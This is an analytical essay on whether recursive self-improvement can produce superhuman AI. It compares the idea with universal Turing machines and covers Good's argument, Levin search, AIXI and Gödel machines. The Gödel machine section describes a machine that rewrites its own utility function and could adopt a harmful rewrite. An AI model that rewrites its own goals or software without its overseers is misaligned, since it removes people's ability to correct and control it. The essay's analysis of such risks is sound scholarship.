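# Can superhuman AI be built by self-improving systems, or is recursive self-improvement only a theoretical possibility?

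## What are universal Turing machines and self-improving AI, and why are they compared?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements also make it better at improving further. People have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly because it could lead to superhuman AI, which outperforms the best humans in one domain or in nearly all of them. It might also lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which the improvement speeds up without outside help. A universal Turing machine, an older idea from mathematical logic, is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program written onto its tape as data.

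Some sceptics compare self-improving AI to a universal Turing machine, which nobody can build in the strict sense because it needs unlimited memory. They think self-improving AI is also possible in theory but can't be built with finite hardware.

### Turing machines

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing wanted to show that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable in that logic. He needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure, so he reduced what a person does when calculating on paper to simple steps.

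Turing's machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to print, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. It has four states because he left every other square free for rough notes.

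| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

A machine with one fixed table does one job. Turing next wrote the table itself as text. He spelled each state as a D followed by As and each symbol as a D followed by Cs, so the top row above becomes DADDCRDAA, which means "in state 1 (DA), on a blank square (D), print 0 (DC), move right (R), and enter state 2 (DAA)." He then replaced the letters with digits, which turned the whole four-row table into a single 47-digit number.

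He then designed the universal machine, which imitates any machine described at the start of its tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains in detail how it works. One part of the tape holds the other machine's rules, and another holds a running record of that machine's tape, state and head position. The universal machine takes the latest state and scanned symbol from the record, compares them with each rule until it finds a match, writes the next entry in the record as that rule requires, and then repeats the cycle. It does all this only by finding, comparing, copying and erasing letters.

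A universal Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine. Since a program is text on a tape, another program can read it, alter it and run the altered version. A program can also do this to its own text, so software that rewrites itself is not unusual. To improve itself, the software also needs an evaluator, such as a proof, a test, a game result or a human judge, to determine whether a change was an improvement.

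Turing idealised memory and time. The tape never runs out, and a function counts as computable however long the machine takes to finish. Without these assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a function might fail to count as computable merely because the memory or the time was too short. The effect is to make negative results very strong: what no Turing machine can compute, no real computer can compute either. Positive results are much weaker. A proof that some function is computable is compatible with the computation needing more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. (A real computer, with its fixed memory, is strictly speaking a finite-state machine and not a Turing machine at all.)

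### Good's argument

The classic case for runaway improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought that the first such machine would most likely incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. The argument itself takes up only a few sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes them and rebuilds the reasoning, roughly like this:

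1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine. A better designer than humans can therefore design something better than that machine.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after it, "and the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

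Good left the fourth step implicit. He also wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his argument does not depend on that date.

A more serious problem is that Good's argument relies on an unstated premise. A machine that is a better designer than its own designers can produce one better machine, but a long series requires every increase in intelligence to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks it is probably the most promising premise for opponents to attack. There may be a ceiling on intelligence. A more intelligent system may not be a better designer. Or returns may shrink, so that a 10% gain in one generation is followed by only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on.

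However, defenders can rely on a finite version of the thesis. Chalmers points out that it could hold for just one class of systems and for only, say, a hundred generations, as long as the improvements add up to superintelligence. Defenders might also use programming ability in place of a single quantity called intelligence, if better programmers can create still better programmers and if the abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, improve along with it. Whether any real ability behaves this way has to be measured.

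People often conflate Good's argument with another one about speed. If computers double in speed for every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Chalmers credits the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Physical limits would end the series early. The argument is also logically independent of Good's, because a machine's thinking speed and its design ability could each improve without the other.

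### What the phrase now covers

I. J. Good imagined machines designing machines without human involvement. Some leading AI companies now use "recursive self-improvement" for much less than that, counting any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Research papers use the term even more broadly, and it now covers at least three different activities.

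The most common kind of self-improving AI is a program that refines its own output or code. For example, a language model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, or an AI agent edits the software that surrounds the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Improvement in such loops eventually levels off. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that makes source code run faster. If the program optimises its own source code, the first pass might bring a 20% gain and the second 3%, and after a few more passes no gains remain. Yampolskiy would not call this recursive, because his definition requires a system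 to get better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory of the same type would not.

AI also helps human researchers build the next AI, and has done so for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell quoted in the Los Angeles Times, describes people using the past generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next generation. At least one laboratory now publishes estimates of how much of its research its models lead. Yampolskiy called this kind of arrangement "indirect" recursive improvement, but he doubted that it deserved the word "self", because the human scientists in the loop stay the same. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2015, because it depends on humans doing a large part of the work, and their share has been shrinking.

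In Good's own version, AI builds its successor without people. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, stresses in the same Los Angeles Times article that the process speeds up as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than humans. In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement a purely theoretical concept, with no working software known to exist. By 2026 companies were setting target dates for it, but they did not claim to have achieved it. Anthropic described its model Claude as still working under human supervision, and Elon Musk said in March that his company xAI had not fully automated the process, though he expected it to do so by 2027 at the latest. Chen and colleagues likewise found few papers on closed loops, in which a system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. They caution that outsiders see the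 most advanced practice only through what the laboratories choose to publish.

Many bad arguments come from confusing these activities. A chatbot's ability to correct its own draft is very little evidence that a chatbot can design its successor.

### The sceptical comparison

A person can be sceptical of self-improving AI and still believe that superhuman AI is possible. In one online exchange, a commenter had no doubt that humans can create superhuman AI but did not know how likely self-optimising AI was. A self-optimising AI changes its own program, or the process that produces its successor, to perform better. As a point against such AI, the commenter quoted Shane Legg's result about the limits of mathematics in discovering powerful prediction algorithms.

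The computer scientist Michael Littman took a similar position in an older interview, *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2062 and a 90% chance by 2112. He said the chance was "essentially zero" that such an AI would modify itself to reach massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or less than five years. He did not think that introspection, even superhuman introspection, could greatly boost intelligence, because intelligence involves experimenting.

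The universal Turing machine makes this doubt more precise. Turing's proof concerns a machine with unlimited tape and time, so it doesn't establish what resources a real machine would need. Good's argument may be similar. He showed, at most, that nothing rules out a chain of ever better designers, and he didn't estimate the resources it would take. Real progress in AI has needed large but finite amounts of hardware, many researchers trying different things, and some luck, and it is unclear why a self-improving program would need any less.

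*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* puts the most emphasis on luck. It grants that intelligence has real advantages over evolution, because it can think ahead, experiment directly, and jump gaps that would stop blind variation. But these advantages may not help when nobody knows what they are looking for. If they don't, the next big idea in AI has to be found by accident, however clever the searcher is.

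Another participant in the online exchange replied that if humans can build something more intelligent than themselves, the chain would stop there only if the new machine lacked some ability its builders had. It is hard to see why it would. This is essentially Good's argument again, and it is reasonable, but it treats "humans" as a single designer. A whole field builds a modern AI system, using a lot of hardware and decades of other people's results. A machine could surpass every individual researcher and still fall short of the field that produced it, unless it can run as many copies of itself as there are researchers and has enough compute (processing power and machine time) for all their experiments. The dispute is therefore again about resources, as the sceptic had argued it should be.

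The comparison is imperfect, though. Turing wrote out the complete table for his universal machine, and real hardware lacks only the endless tape. Nobody has written out the program for an AI that improves itself to a superhuman level. But unlike a universal machine, such an AI would not need anything infinite, because a finite number of improvements would be enough if they were large enough.

### Four claims

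Someone who asks whether self-improving systems can produce superhuman AI may be asking about any of four claims, and one can consistently accept some and reject others.

1. Self-improvement is logically possible: no theorem forbids a program from making itself better, repeatedly.
2. It works with affordable memory and time.
3. It can reach superhuman ability, in one domain or in nearly all.
4. It runs away: the gains come faster and faster without outside help.

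People who compare self-improving AI to a universal Turing machine are mainly arguing that it would take too many resources to be practical. Littman put the chance of rapid, runaway self-improvement at "essentially zero", an answer he could give while expecting human-level AI within the century.

A system can reach superhuman ability without runaway self-improvement, though these are the two outcomes people most often treat as one. Suppose the best human scores 100 on some scale of ability, and a program starts at 95 and improves itself with the shrinking returns in Chalmers's example: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time. The program passes the best human in its first round, reaching 104.5, then climbs to about 109.7 and 112.5 in the next two rounds and eventually levels off a little above 115.

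## Does finite memory make universal computation merely theoretical?

Every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so it is strictly a finite-state machine. It has a limited number of possible states, and its current state and any input determine the next one. A laptop's state is the complete contents of its memory and processor at one instant. There are so many possible states, though, that this classification has few practical consequences.

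### Counting the states

Three bits of memory have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible contents, and each further bit doubles the number. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so it has 2 to the power 8 billion possible contents, a number about 2.4 billion digits long.

In theory, finite memory changes what we can find out about a computer. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. No general method exists for Turing machines, which have unlimited memory. Suppose a checking program always gave the right answer. A second program could run the checker on its own text, then loop forever if the answer is "stops" and stop if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so it can't always be right.

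If a machine has finite memory and receives no outside input, an observer can find out whether it will ever stop by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. A machine with eight states, for example, must have repeated one if it runs for more than eight steps. Each state determines the next, so the machine will then go round the same cycle forever.

A machine with one gigabyte of memory could run for 10 to the power 2.4 billion steps before repeating a state. A processor running a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26. Counting the steps could take a second gigabyte. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made this point in 1967 about a computer with only a million two-state parts, and he warned against relying heavily on arguments that depend only on the number of states being finite.

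Whether finite memory limits a machine in practice depends on how quickly the memory a task needs grows with the length of the input. Suppose a machine reads a long string of bits once, from start to end, and must report whether the second half mirrors the first. It has to store the whole first half, so with one gigabyte of memory it will fail on some strings longer than two gigabytes. If it only has to check that the string contains as many 0s as 1s, it can just keep a running difference, and a one-gigabyte counter would not overflow on any string that could physically exist.

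### From Turing's paper to the Manchester Baby

The first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory came twelve years after Turing described his universal machine on paper. Most of the remaining difficulty was in storing bits. ENIAC, finished in 1946, was electronic and general-purpose, but it was programmed with switches and patch cords, and changing the program could take days. John von Neumann had already described a stored-program computer in a widely circulated paper when Turing presented his own design in February 1946, but neither had a memory device good enough to build one. The main candidate stored bits as pulses of sound travelling through a tube of mercury. It was heavy and expensive, and a program had to wait for the pulse it needed to come round.

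Max Newman, a mathematician who had worked on the Colossus codebreaking machine, started a computer project at Manchester with money from the Royal Society. He brought I. J. Good, who would publish his argument about ultraintelligent machines in 1965. In 1947 Good proposed twelve basic operations for a small computer, and the Manchester machine used roughly a subset of them. Newman also recruited Freddie Williams, an engineer who had worked on radar. Williams and his colleague Tom Kilburn stored bits as spots of electric charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube. The charge leaked away in about a fifth of a second, so the circuits had to keep reading and rewriting the bits.

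They built a computer around this tube mainly to show that the tube worked. Its official name was the Small-Scale Experimental Machine, but people called it the Baby. Its main memory held 1,024 bits, according to the Centre for Computing History's *The Manchester Baby, the world's first stored program computer*. The University of Manchester's *The Manchester Small Scale Experimental Machine* dates its first successful run to 21 June 1948 and credits Kilburn with the program, which had 17 instructions and looked for the largest proper divisor of 262,144 by trying every smaller number in turn. The hardware could only subtract and negate, so it divided by repeated subtraction. After 52 minutes and about 3.5 million operations, it reached the right answer, 131,072.

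Like every computer since, the Baby was a finite-state machine without the endless tape of Turing's theoretical machine, although even its 1,024 bits of memory had about 10^308 possible contents. Its successor, the Manchester Mark 1, was working by April 1949 and became the prototype for a computer that Ferranti sold commercially. Still, a sceptic about self-improving AI could fairly point out that the missing part, a practical electronic memory, came out of wartime radar research unrelated to Turing's proof, and that a funded team had to turn it into a computer.

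### Why a finite stand-in was good enough

Any calculation that finishes uses only a finite amount of tape. So for every calculation that a universal Turing machine can complete, some finite computer is large enough to complete it too, and an owner who runs out of memory can often add more. Within the limits of its memory, one general-purpose machine can do the work of countless special-purpose ones. That would be of little use if it were too slow at imitating them to be practical, and Turing's paper did not make it obvious that this wouldn't be the case.

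Turing's own universal machine is very slow because it writes out a new record of the imitated machine's tape after every step. If that record grows by one square per step, imitating T steps requires writing about T²/2 squares, and moving the head back and forth takes additional time.

In 1966 F. C. Hennie and R. E. Stearns proved that a universal machine with two tapes can do much better, taking at most some constant times T log T steps. The constant depends on which machine it imitates but not on how long that machine runs. Their universal machine keeps the squares in current use under its head and moves the rest of the contents past it. Moving everything at every step would be slow, so they divided the tape into blocks of doubling size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) with some spare room in each. Most steps disturb only the small blocks near the head. A block of a thousand squares moves only about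 once in a thousand steps, so the moves for each block size take a total number of steps roughly proportional to T, and there are only about log T sizes.

| Steps imitated (T) | T log₂ T | T²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | about 20 million | 500 billion |
| 1 billion | about 30 billion | 500 million billion |

Real computers can do even better, because they can fetch any item in memory without passing through the others. A program that imitates another processor typically runs a limited number of instructions for each one it imitates. This might make it ten or a hundred times slower, which is inconvenient but rarely makes it unusable.

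### Approximation cost

An idealised result tends to matter in practice when a real machine can approximate it with only modest extra time, extra memory or loss of quality, and to remain theoretical otherwise. Universal computation turned out to meet this condition.

Many theoretical results have never been put to practical use. A "galactic algorithm", for example, outperforms every alternative on large enough inputs, but nobody uses it because the inputs would have to be absurdly large. Suppose one method takes n² steps on an input of size n, and another takes 10^20 × n. The second is faster only when n exceeds 10^20, and at that point both need 10^40 steps. A computer running a billion billion steps per second would take over 300 trillion years to finish.

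Real cases are less extreme but similar. The asymptotically fastest known method for multiplying whole numbers, from 2019, uses a 1,729-dimensional version of a standard mathematical transform. Its inventors hoped that refinements might one day make it practical for numbers with only billions or trillions of digits. Programmers do use Strassen's method to multiply n-by-n matrices, which takes about n^2.81 operations instead of the schoolbook method's n³. They don't use its successors, which take only about n^2.37, because the constant factors are enormous. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy gives the same warning about self-improving software, because the usual notation for comparing algorithms leaves out constant factors, which can reverse the algorithms' ranking in practice.

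An approximation that takes too much computation today can also become practical later, though somebody still has to show how. In 1960, Robert Gallager invented a family of error-correcting codes that came close to the best performance then thought possible. Engineers mostly ignored them because decoding was too demanding for the hardware of the day. Other researchers rediscovered the codes in 1996, and they are now widely used.

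The computing resources that self-improving AI needs depend on which idealisation a real system is meant to approximate. Levin search, which tries all possible programs, and AIXI, a mathematical definition of an optimal agent, are extremely demanding. Good's chain of designers has no specified program, so nobody can work out from theory what resources it would need.

### Language models as universal computers

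The same issue about memory arises for today's language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can take only a limited number of tokens into account. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) notes that such a model is equivalent to a finite-state machine if it always gives the same output for the same input. He then shows that adding an external memory is enough to make it universal, without changing the model itself.

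His system's memory is a table of names and values. One entry holds the next prompt. In each cycle, a simple program fetches that prompt, fills in any values it refers to, and passes it to the model. It then searches the model's reply for assignments such as "set this square to 1", stores them in the table, and starts again. This helper code only finds and replaces patterns in text and adds or subtracts small amounts, so it can't be the source of the universality.

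Schuurmans used this arrangement to imitate a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. He wrote one prompt for each state. There were 29 combinations of state and symbol to check, because one state behaves the same way for both symbols. Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, gave the right reply in all 29. Because he set the model to always choose its most likely output, it would give the same replies every time, and the imitation would stay correct for any number of steps.

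The proof is sound, but the model plays a very small part in it. It acts as a 29-row lookup table, which a person could apply by hand. Even so, Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, and that he couldn't get reliable results when a prompt contained an "else" clause. The method is also extremely inefficient. At the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a model of this size does about a trillion operations per token, and each step of the simulated machine takes many tokens. An ordinary processor could do the same step in a handful of operations.

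Later work removed the separate memory table and used the model's own text as the memory. This can give universality only if the text can grow. In the set-up that *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) analyses, the model repeatedly reads from the front of a string and appends to the end. If every step deletes one symbol and adds one, the string never gets longer and the system is not universal, but it can be if some steps may add two symbols.

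In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested this on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a publicly available model from Meta. They translated the same 15-state machine into 1,857 rules, each of which takes two symbols and produces one or two. Only 14 rules produce two symbols, and these let the memory grow. An automated trial-and-error search found a prompt that made the model follow all 1,857 rules correctly.

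They then did the same with untrained models, whose parameters were random. No ordinary prompt would work on such a model, so they trained a codebook that translates the rules' symbols into inputs the random network handles correctly, and translates its outputs back. Networks of several designs passed above a certain minimum size. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a language model's universality does not come from training, and that training adds "programmability", making it easier for people to find a suitable prompt.

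They also argue that inherent computational limits can't explain a language model's failures at planning or reasoning, since a prompt exists for every computable behaviour. This is true, but a very weak defence of the model. With enough extra memory, the Baby could have run a superhuman chess program in 1948, but nobody had the program, and a single move would have taken an absurdly long time. Likewise, the right prompt for a hard problem might be a complete solution method that somebody else has worked out.

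### What the analogy can settle

An untrained random network and a capable language model can both be universal computers, but only the language model is useful for research. Self-improvement concerns how well and how fast a system works with the memory and time it has, whereas universality concerns what a machine can compute with unlimited amounts of both. A program and its much-improved successor can run on the same universal computer, so the computer's universality can't explain the difference between them.

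Galactic algorithms still give sceptics some support, because they show that a method can be proven to work yet need too much time or memory to be practical. Yampolskiy goes further and says that even the possibility of recursively self-improving software remains unproven.

The fact that hardware is finite is a much weaker argument. Every useful computer is finite, and people built the Manchester Baby and sold its successors even though a true universal Turing machine, which needs unlimited memory, cannot be built. Yampolskiy begins his case against recursive self-improvement with the physical limits on computation, but then concedes that we are obviously far from any limit set by the amount of matter available. A sceptic therefore needs some reason to think that the particular resources required for recursive self-improvement are out of reach.

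### A universal level of learning?

Perhaps the better comparison is with universality in learning. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether there is a level of ability at which a learning program can improve itself without limit, much as there is a level of complexity at which a computing machine can imitate all others. He was responding to what AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the view that the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit is mistaken because every attempt to build one had stalled.

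Hall separates this from two easier claims. One is that people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves. That AI could then build another equal, and the series might go on forever without any improvement. The other is that an AI would get faster as hardware improved. Hall calculated that if hardware kept improving as it had, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times faster than a person thinks. It could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. He tries to leave speed out of the definition because a faster machine might still have the same limit on what it can learn.

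He presents the opposing case fairly. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. Individual humans learn quickly in childhood and then level off, and none has shown runaway self-improvement. A third argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalise from limited evidence. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but restrict what the learner can learn, so any learner fast enough to be useful should also be limited.

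Hall's main reply is to point to the scientific community. An individual scientist has a poor memory, becomes set in his ways and dies, but science as a whole overcomes these limits and has repeatedly replaced its basic assumptions. A community can also try many biases, while an individual is stuck with one, which answers the argument from bias. Science has no apparent upper bound on what it can learn. Hall argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a machine that emulates the whole community. He concludes that universality is possible and that at least one example, the scientific community, already exists.

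This is a good argument against a fixed ceiling, but it is much weaker than Turing's. Turing specified a mechanism that anyone can check, while Hall defines his universal level by its result, unlimited improvement, without giving a mechanism. His evidence is that science has kept advancing for a few centuries, but the number of scientists and their funding also grew enormously in that time. That growth may explain the progress, so the evidence doesn't show that a scientific community of fixed size could improve without limit.

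He also suggests that the average person may fall just below the threshold, because research seems to need an IQ of about 140 and roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. This is very speculative, since the number of people in such jobs depends on how many jobs there are.

The step from one human-level machine to an emulated community hides a large cost as well. By Hall's estimate, in 2007 only the top ten or so supercomputers in the world could have run a single human-level AI, even if somebody had possessed the software. He accepted the consequence. Human-level AIs would first have to reach the standard of research scientists, and there would have to be a community of them, before self-improvement could feed on itself without limit, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined. (He also expected the early ones to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than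 programmers, which looks wrong now that researchers use AI models to write code for the next generation.)

Hall's conclusion about humans relies on the same idealisation as Turing's machine. If human intelligence is universal in his sense, people could learn anything a machine could "given world enough and time", and machines would differ from us only in speed and capacity. But that difference could be enough for superhuman AI, for example if a person needed ten thousand years to follow what a machine had worked out in an afternoon.

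## What would a provably optimal self-improver cost to run?

Good and Hall gave no program for their machines, but between 1973 and 2003 Leonid Levin, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described general problem solvers precisely enough to prove them optimal, in senses that need careful interpretation. Only Schmidhuber's design, the Gödel machine, rewrites its own program. It uses Levin's search method and, like Hutter's algorithms, relies on formal proofs, so the older designs help show how much computation it would need.

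### Levin search

Levin search, from 1973, is for problems whose answers are quick to check. For example, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the two primes whose product is a given 600-digit number, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Levin search runs every possible program, checks each one's output, and stops at the first correct answer.

There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have equal shares of the computer's time. A program l bits long gets a share of 1/2^l. This gives a 3-bit program an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program about a thousandth. As long as no program is the beginning of a longer one, the shares never add up to more than 1.

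Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version of Levin search for a computer that runs one program at a time. The search runs in rounds, each with twice as many steps as the one before. In a round of T steps, each l-bit program runs for at most T/2^l steps, so a solution that is l bits long and needs t steps will finish once T reaches t × 2^l. The earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so the total is less than twice the last round's time.

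The search therefore takes roughly 2^l times as long as running the solution, where l is the solution's length in bits. If the solution is 100 bits long (about a dozen characters of text) and runs in one second, finding it takes about 10^30 seconds, or around three trillion times the age of the universe.

| Length of a solution that runs in one second | Approximate search time |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days |
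| 30 bits | 34 years |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10^22 years |

A computer a million times faster could search for programs only 20 bits longer in the same time.

Levin search is still optimal by the usual theoretical measure of speed, because the factor 2^l depends on the length of the solution program and not on the size of the problem. If some undiscovered program factors n-digit numbers in n³ steps, Levin search also takes a number of steps proportional to n³. But the constant factor is so large that Levin search is an extreme example of a "galactic" algorithm, one that is fast in theory but too slow to use in practice.

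In 1985 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to shorten the search. The searcher stores its solutions to earlier problems, and new programs can refer to them by short codes. If two 10-bit references can replace a 100-bit solution, the search time drops from 10^30 seconds to 12 days. This is a modest kind of self-improvement, since each success can make later searches faster. However, somebody has to supply the problems in an order that keeps each solution only a short step from earlier ones.

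### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search is no help when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoided this restriction by searching through proofs. His algorithm starts with a program that is correct but possibly slow, and divides the computer's time among three processes:

1. A tenth of the time goes to writing out all possible proofs, shortest first. Whenever a proof shows that some other program always gives the same output as the original and stays within a certain time limit, the algorithm adds that program to a list.
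2. Another tenth goes to calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
3. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far. If it doesn't finish, the algorithm tries again with twice as many steps, switching to a better program if the list now has one.

Hutter proved that for any program p that a proof could add to the list, the total time on an input x is at most

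5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the proven time limit of p, and d and c are constants that depend on p but not on x. Suppose that there is an undiscovered method for multiplying n-by-n matrices in about n² log n steps, and that someone could prove it correct. On large enough matrices, Hutter's algorithm would already take at most about five times as long as that method's proven limit.

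The constants make the algorithm impractical. For a proof of L bits, c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², ignoring a further constant. Even for a very short proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c is about 10^309 steps. The algorithm takes these steps only once if it keeps its list for later inputs, but in practice it would never finish the first input.

Hutter called his own bounds "tremendous" and asked whether searching for the asymptotically fastest programs would typically produce ones that are slow at practical problem sizes. His examples seemed to suggest that it would, but he thought this might be due to "our inability to do better".

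Chedid later claimed to replace these overheads with a single factor that grows only with the square of the proof's length. This doesn't seem right, because his algorithm doesn't check a proof of L bits until its budget has reached 2^L steps, so the exponential overhead remains. He assumes that the search stops within the faster program's time limit.

### AIXI and its bounded version

Many tasks don't have a single correct answer. A robot, for instance, has to keep acting in a world it only partly understands. Hutter defined AIXI as the best possible agent for such tasks. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives more initial weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon.

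No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with the weights AIXI gives them. An agent built for one environment can still beat AIXI there. But AIXI is incomputable, so no program can run it exactly, even with unlimited time.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward that action will bring. A program could print a huge estimate, so AIXI-tl accepts only programs that can be proved, within a set proof length, never to overestimate. Before it starts to act, it searches for these proofs by checking every possible string of that length. Then, for each decision, it runs all the accepted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

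This takes up to about t × 2^l steps per decision. If l is 100 bits and t is one second's work, the agent could need about 10^30 seconds per decision, but a 100-bit program is far too short to be a capable agent. If programs could be up to one gigabyte, 2^l would be a number 2.4 billion digits long. The set-up phase would take even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

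*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concludes that if any program can outperform human intelligence, then AIXI-tl can too, in the same time up to a very large constant factor. This is less impressive than it sounds, because AIXI-tl would contain the superhuman program only by containing every program of that size. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters. AIXI-tl would also exclude even a brilliant program if it lacked a short enough proof that its estimates are reliable.

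AIXI shows how much an agent could learn from its observations with unlimited computation. For example, it needs very little extra information to break a standard encryption scheme, because the public key already determines the secret one. But AIXI-tl would take an impractically long time to work out the secret key.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

AIXI learns about the world, but its method of choosing actions never changes. Levin search and Hutter's algorithms also have fixed search procedures, so they can never remove their own slowdowns. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) wrote that these slowdowns typically far exceed a factor of 10^1000. He designed a machine that can rewrite all of its software, including the part that searches for improvements.

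Its initial program has two parts that share the computer's time. The problem solver interacts with the world and can be any standard learning algorithm, even a mediocre one. The proof searcher looks for changes to the software that are provably worth making.

The machine also needs a utility function to define success. A typical choice is its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. This accounts for computation time, because searching for proofs leaves less time to earn rewards.

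The proofs start from axioms stored in the initial program. These cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the initial program itself, bit by bit
- rewards and costs (for example, that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1)
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may only be a range of possibilities
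- ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability theory
- the utility function.

A program that contains a complete description of itself may sound circular, but programs that print their own text are a familiar exercise.

The proof searcher applies Levin search to "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. It searches over these programs, rather than writing out every proof in order of length as Hutter's algorithm does, because a short program can sometimes produce a very long proof. A technique can change the proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, recording the current contents of part of the memory, or deleting a line, so it can't introduce an invalid step.

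The technique also writes a second program that would carry out the rewrite. The search succeeds when the proof ends with a theorem of the form "running this rewrite at time t gives higher utility than continuing with the current software". The machine then checks that time t hasn't already passed and hands control to the second program. The rewrite can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms, or even the utility function, although a new utility function has to be better according to the old one.

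Schmidhuber gives examples of changes that the machine might prove worthwhile. It could change how it divides its time between acting and searching, or carry out experiments to learn more about its environment. A machine that will run for a hundred years might find a proof that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

### Why the rewrite is optimal

One might expect such a machine to accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one later. Suppose it earns 1 point a day and has 1,000 days left. Rewrite A would earn 2 points a day but delete the proof searcher. If the machine waits 100 days, it will find rewrite B, which would earn 3 points a day.

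Rewrite A is worth 2,000 points, while waiting is worth 100 + 2,700 = 2,800, so if the axioms are true, the machine can't prove that A is better than waiting. Suppose instead that a different version of A keeps the proof searcher, and that the search takes just as long. With this version, the machine would earn 200 points in the first 100 days and 2,700 after switching to B, for a total of 2,900. It could adopt this version if it found a proof that doing so is better than waiting.

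Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. If the machine keeps its current software, it also keeps searching, so the utility of continuing already reflects every rewrite the search might find later. A proof that switching beats continuing therefore also shows that switching beats waiting for any of those rewrites. The utility of switching also reflects the changes the new software will make to itself, so the machine doesn't need a separate procedure for improving its improver, another for improving that one, and so on.

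The rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms, utility function and searcher the machine currently has. Schmidhuber assumes the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. If they misdescribe the environment, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful and adopt it.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. It applies to any rewrite the machine makes, but a Gödel machine that ran its mediocre initial program for its entire lifetime would still be consistent with it.

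### What stops it in practice

The machine can speed up its proof searcher only after proving that the change is worthwhile, and it has to find the first such proof with the original, slow searcher. Suppose proof techniques are written in a language with 32 instructions and the shortest useful technique has 20 of them. There are 32^20 = 2^100 possible techniques of that length. If the useful one runs in one second, the search again takes about 10^30 seconds.

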